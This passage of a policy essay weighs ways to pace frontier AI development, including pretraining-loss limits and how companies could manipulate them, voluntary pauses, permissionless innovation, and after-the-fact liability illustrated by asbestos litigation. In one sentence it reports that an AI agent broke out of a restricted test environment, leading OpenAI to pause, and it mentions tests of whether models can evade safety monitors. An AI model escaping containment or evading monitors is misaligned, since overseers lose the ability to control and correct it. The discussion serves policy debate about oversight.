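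A few days later, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which Mowshowitz quotes in full in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Kaplan thought that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and that a company can easily manipulate it. He also thought that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they train a model by rewarding good results, and that this may be more dangerous.

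As evidence for the first drawback, he compares loss with a capability index, which combines many test results into one score. The table shows the figures Faisal (2026) gives for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

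The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores, because OpenAI had done much more reinforcement learning on the later ones. A floor of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. Anthropic has an interest in how its competitor is limited, and the scores come from its own version of the index. But the same pattern appears in three of Anthropic's models, which had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

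A company could manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to make the model very bad at predicting an unimportant 1 percent of tokens. If this added 100 bits to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss would rise by 1 bit, from 2 to 3 in the example above. Perplexity would double from 4 to 8, but the model would be just as useful. Auditors would have to read the training data and code to catch this.

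Larsen and his co-authors also worry that, while a limit is in force, researchers would go on discovering better training methods without using them on the largest models. If somebody then lifted or broke the limit, or stole the methods, AI could improve very quickly and make up much of the lost time. They still support a limit on perplexity, ideally combined with other measures, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare. They think egregious cheating would probably come to light, and that companies could amend a flawed standard later.

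Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside each company would check the results. This system would be harder to cheat but slower and more expensive, and the auditors might come to depend on the companies they worked in.

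Kaplan thinks loss is a far better measure of capability than training compute, on which California and the EU have based their rules. A compute threshold can miss leading models. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, California's threshold, though some of them were among the most capable models in the world.

A better measure wouldn't solve the enforcement problem. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since requiring proof of safeguards would constrain companies if somebody enforced it. Without a penalty, though, each company would be in the same position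 as the two firms that both rush even though both prefer mutual restraint.

Some companies have slowed down on their own, at least briefly. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment. Constantin reports that the company says this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (how closely its behavior matches its developers' intentions), according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said this delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed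 limit’ on AI* (2026).

These delays count against the strong version of the autonomy claim, because companies chose to wait while their rivals were free to go ahead. They count only a little against Marchant, because a six-week wait is not a halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could already slow companies down with little preparation, starting with a compulsory temporary pause that would also cover models used only inside a company. A government could impose the penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks, but not on developers in other countries.

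### The case for leaving the gap open

Thierer would mostly leave the gap alone. He defends "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try a new technology unless somebody can show that it will do serious harm. Critics would therefore have to justify a restriction, unlike in drug regulation, where the company has to justify its product. He believes that a government that regulates for worst cases will prevent many good outcomes that nobody can yet describe. He regards the pacing problem as real but expects people to "muddle through", as they have before, with the help of soft law. He even sees some good in slow law, because it forces governments to rethink how they regulate.

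The American internet is the usual example of light regulation. In the 1990s nobody needed a license to start a search engine or an online shop, and in 1997 the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead. American companies came to dominate the industry. A large home market and plentiful investment helped too, so it's hard to say how much of their success came from the policy. The United States also went without a general privacy law, which some people regard as a drawback.

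But Congress did legislate early for the internet. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for what its users wrote, partly because it removed some offensive posts, so a company that removed nothing would have been safer. Less than nine months later, Congress passed Section 230, which protected websites from most such claims. Part of the freedom that Thierer's side celebrates therefore came from a statute about a specific technology, which replaced a rule made by a judge.

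This history is awkward for Dickinson, who prefers judges to legislators. He argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that general law on injuries, contracts, property and crime is already fit to govern new technologies: "Fraud is still fraud." Judges adjust it one case at a time, after they have seen what happened. Legislators have to guess where a technology is going, and they can't gather the detailed, scattered knowledge that a good guess would require. A mistaken guess may lock in an early design. Regulated companies also have much more reason to lobby than ordinary voters do, so they may end up shaping the rules. Dickinson accepts some new law, but he wants changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

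His example of how rules protect large companies is a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Small platforms found this impossible or far too expensive, and one of them, Bluesky, stopped operating in the state. This is good evidence that a rule can hurt small competitors more than the companies it was aimed at, but weaker evidence against early regulation, because social media had been popular for almost twenty years when the law passed.

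The Prodigy case shows that judges can make bad guesses too. Dickinson could reply, perhaps rightly, that this was one trial court's ruling and that higher courts would have corrected it in time. The steamboat and telegraph cases show that judges can adapt old law sensibly, though sometimes slowly.

### When a court acts too late

The main difficulty with relying on courts is that they mostly act after somebody has been hurt. Clarence Borel started work as an insulator in 1936 and breathed asbestos dust for more than thirty years. He sued the manufacturers in 1969 and died the next year. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict in his favor, and thousands of other workers then sued. The court applied general law, as Dickinson recommends, and the result was probably just. But by then asbestos was in buildings across the country, and many workers who had already breathed the dust would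 fall ill whatever the judges did.

The asbestos companies also could not pay for all the harm. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The fund it set up for victims soon ran short of money, and by 1995 it was paying only 10 percent of each claim's value.

A company also has less reason to prevent damage that it couldn't fully pay for. Suppose a company worth $5 billion sells a product with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would save other people far more than it cost.

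Harm spread thinly may never reach a court. A child who grew up beside a busy road in 1960 couldn't show which company's lead had entered her blood, or what she would have been like without it. If ten million people each lose $50 because of a product, the total loss is $500 million, but none of them would hire a lawyer over $50. They can sometimes sue as a group if they discover the harm and can prove its cause.

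These objections don't apply to every technology. Dickinson's approach suits harms that are visible, repeated and small enough for the responsible company to pay for, such as stolen luggage on a steamboat. It is poorly suited to slow poisons and rare disasters, and a technology may be in wide use before anyone knows which kind of harm it will cause.

Compulsory insurance is a partial remedy that Dickinson might accept, because legislators could apply it to any dangerous activity. American law has required the owners of nuclear power stations to carry it since 1957. An insurer has a reason to act before an accident, and can do so by inspecting plants and charging more for those that are carelessly run. But the same law caps what the industry has to pay, which leaves the public to bear the rest of the cost of a very large accident. Insurance payments also can't recall an organism that is reproducing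 in the wild.
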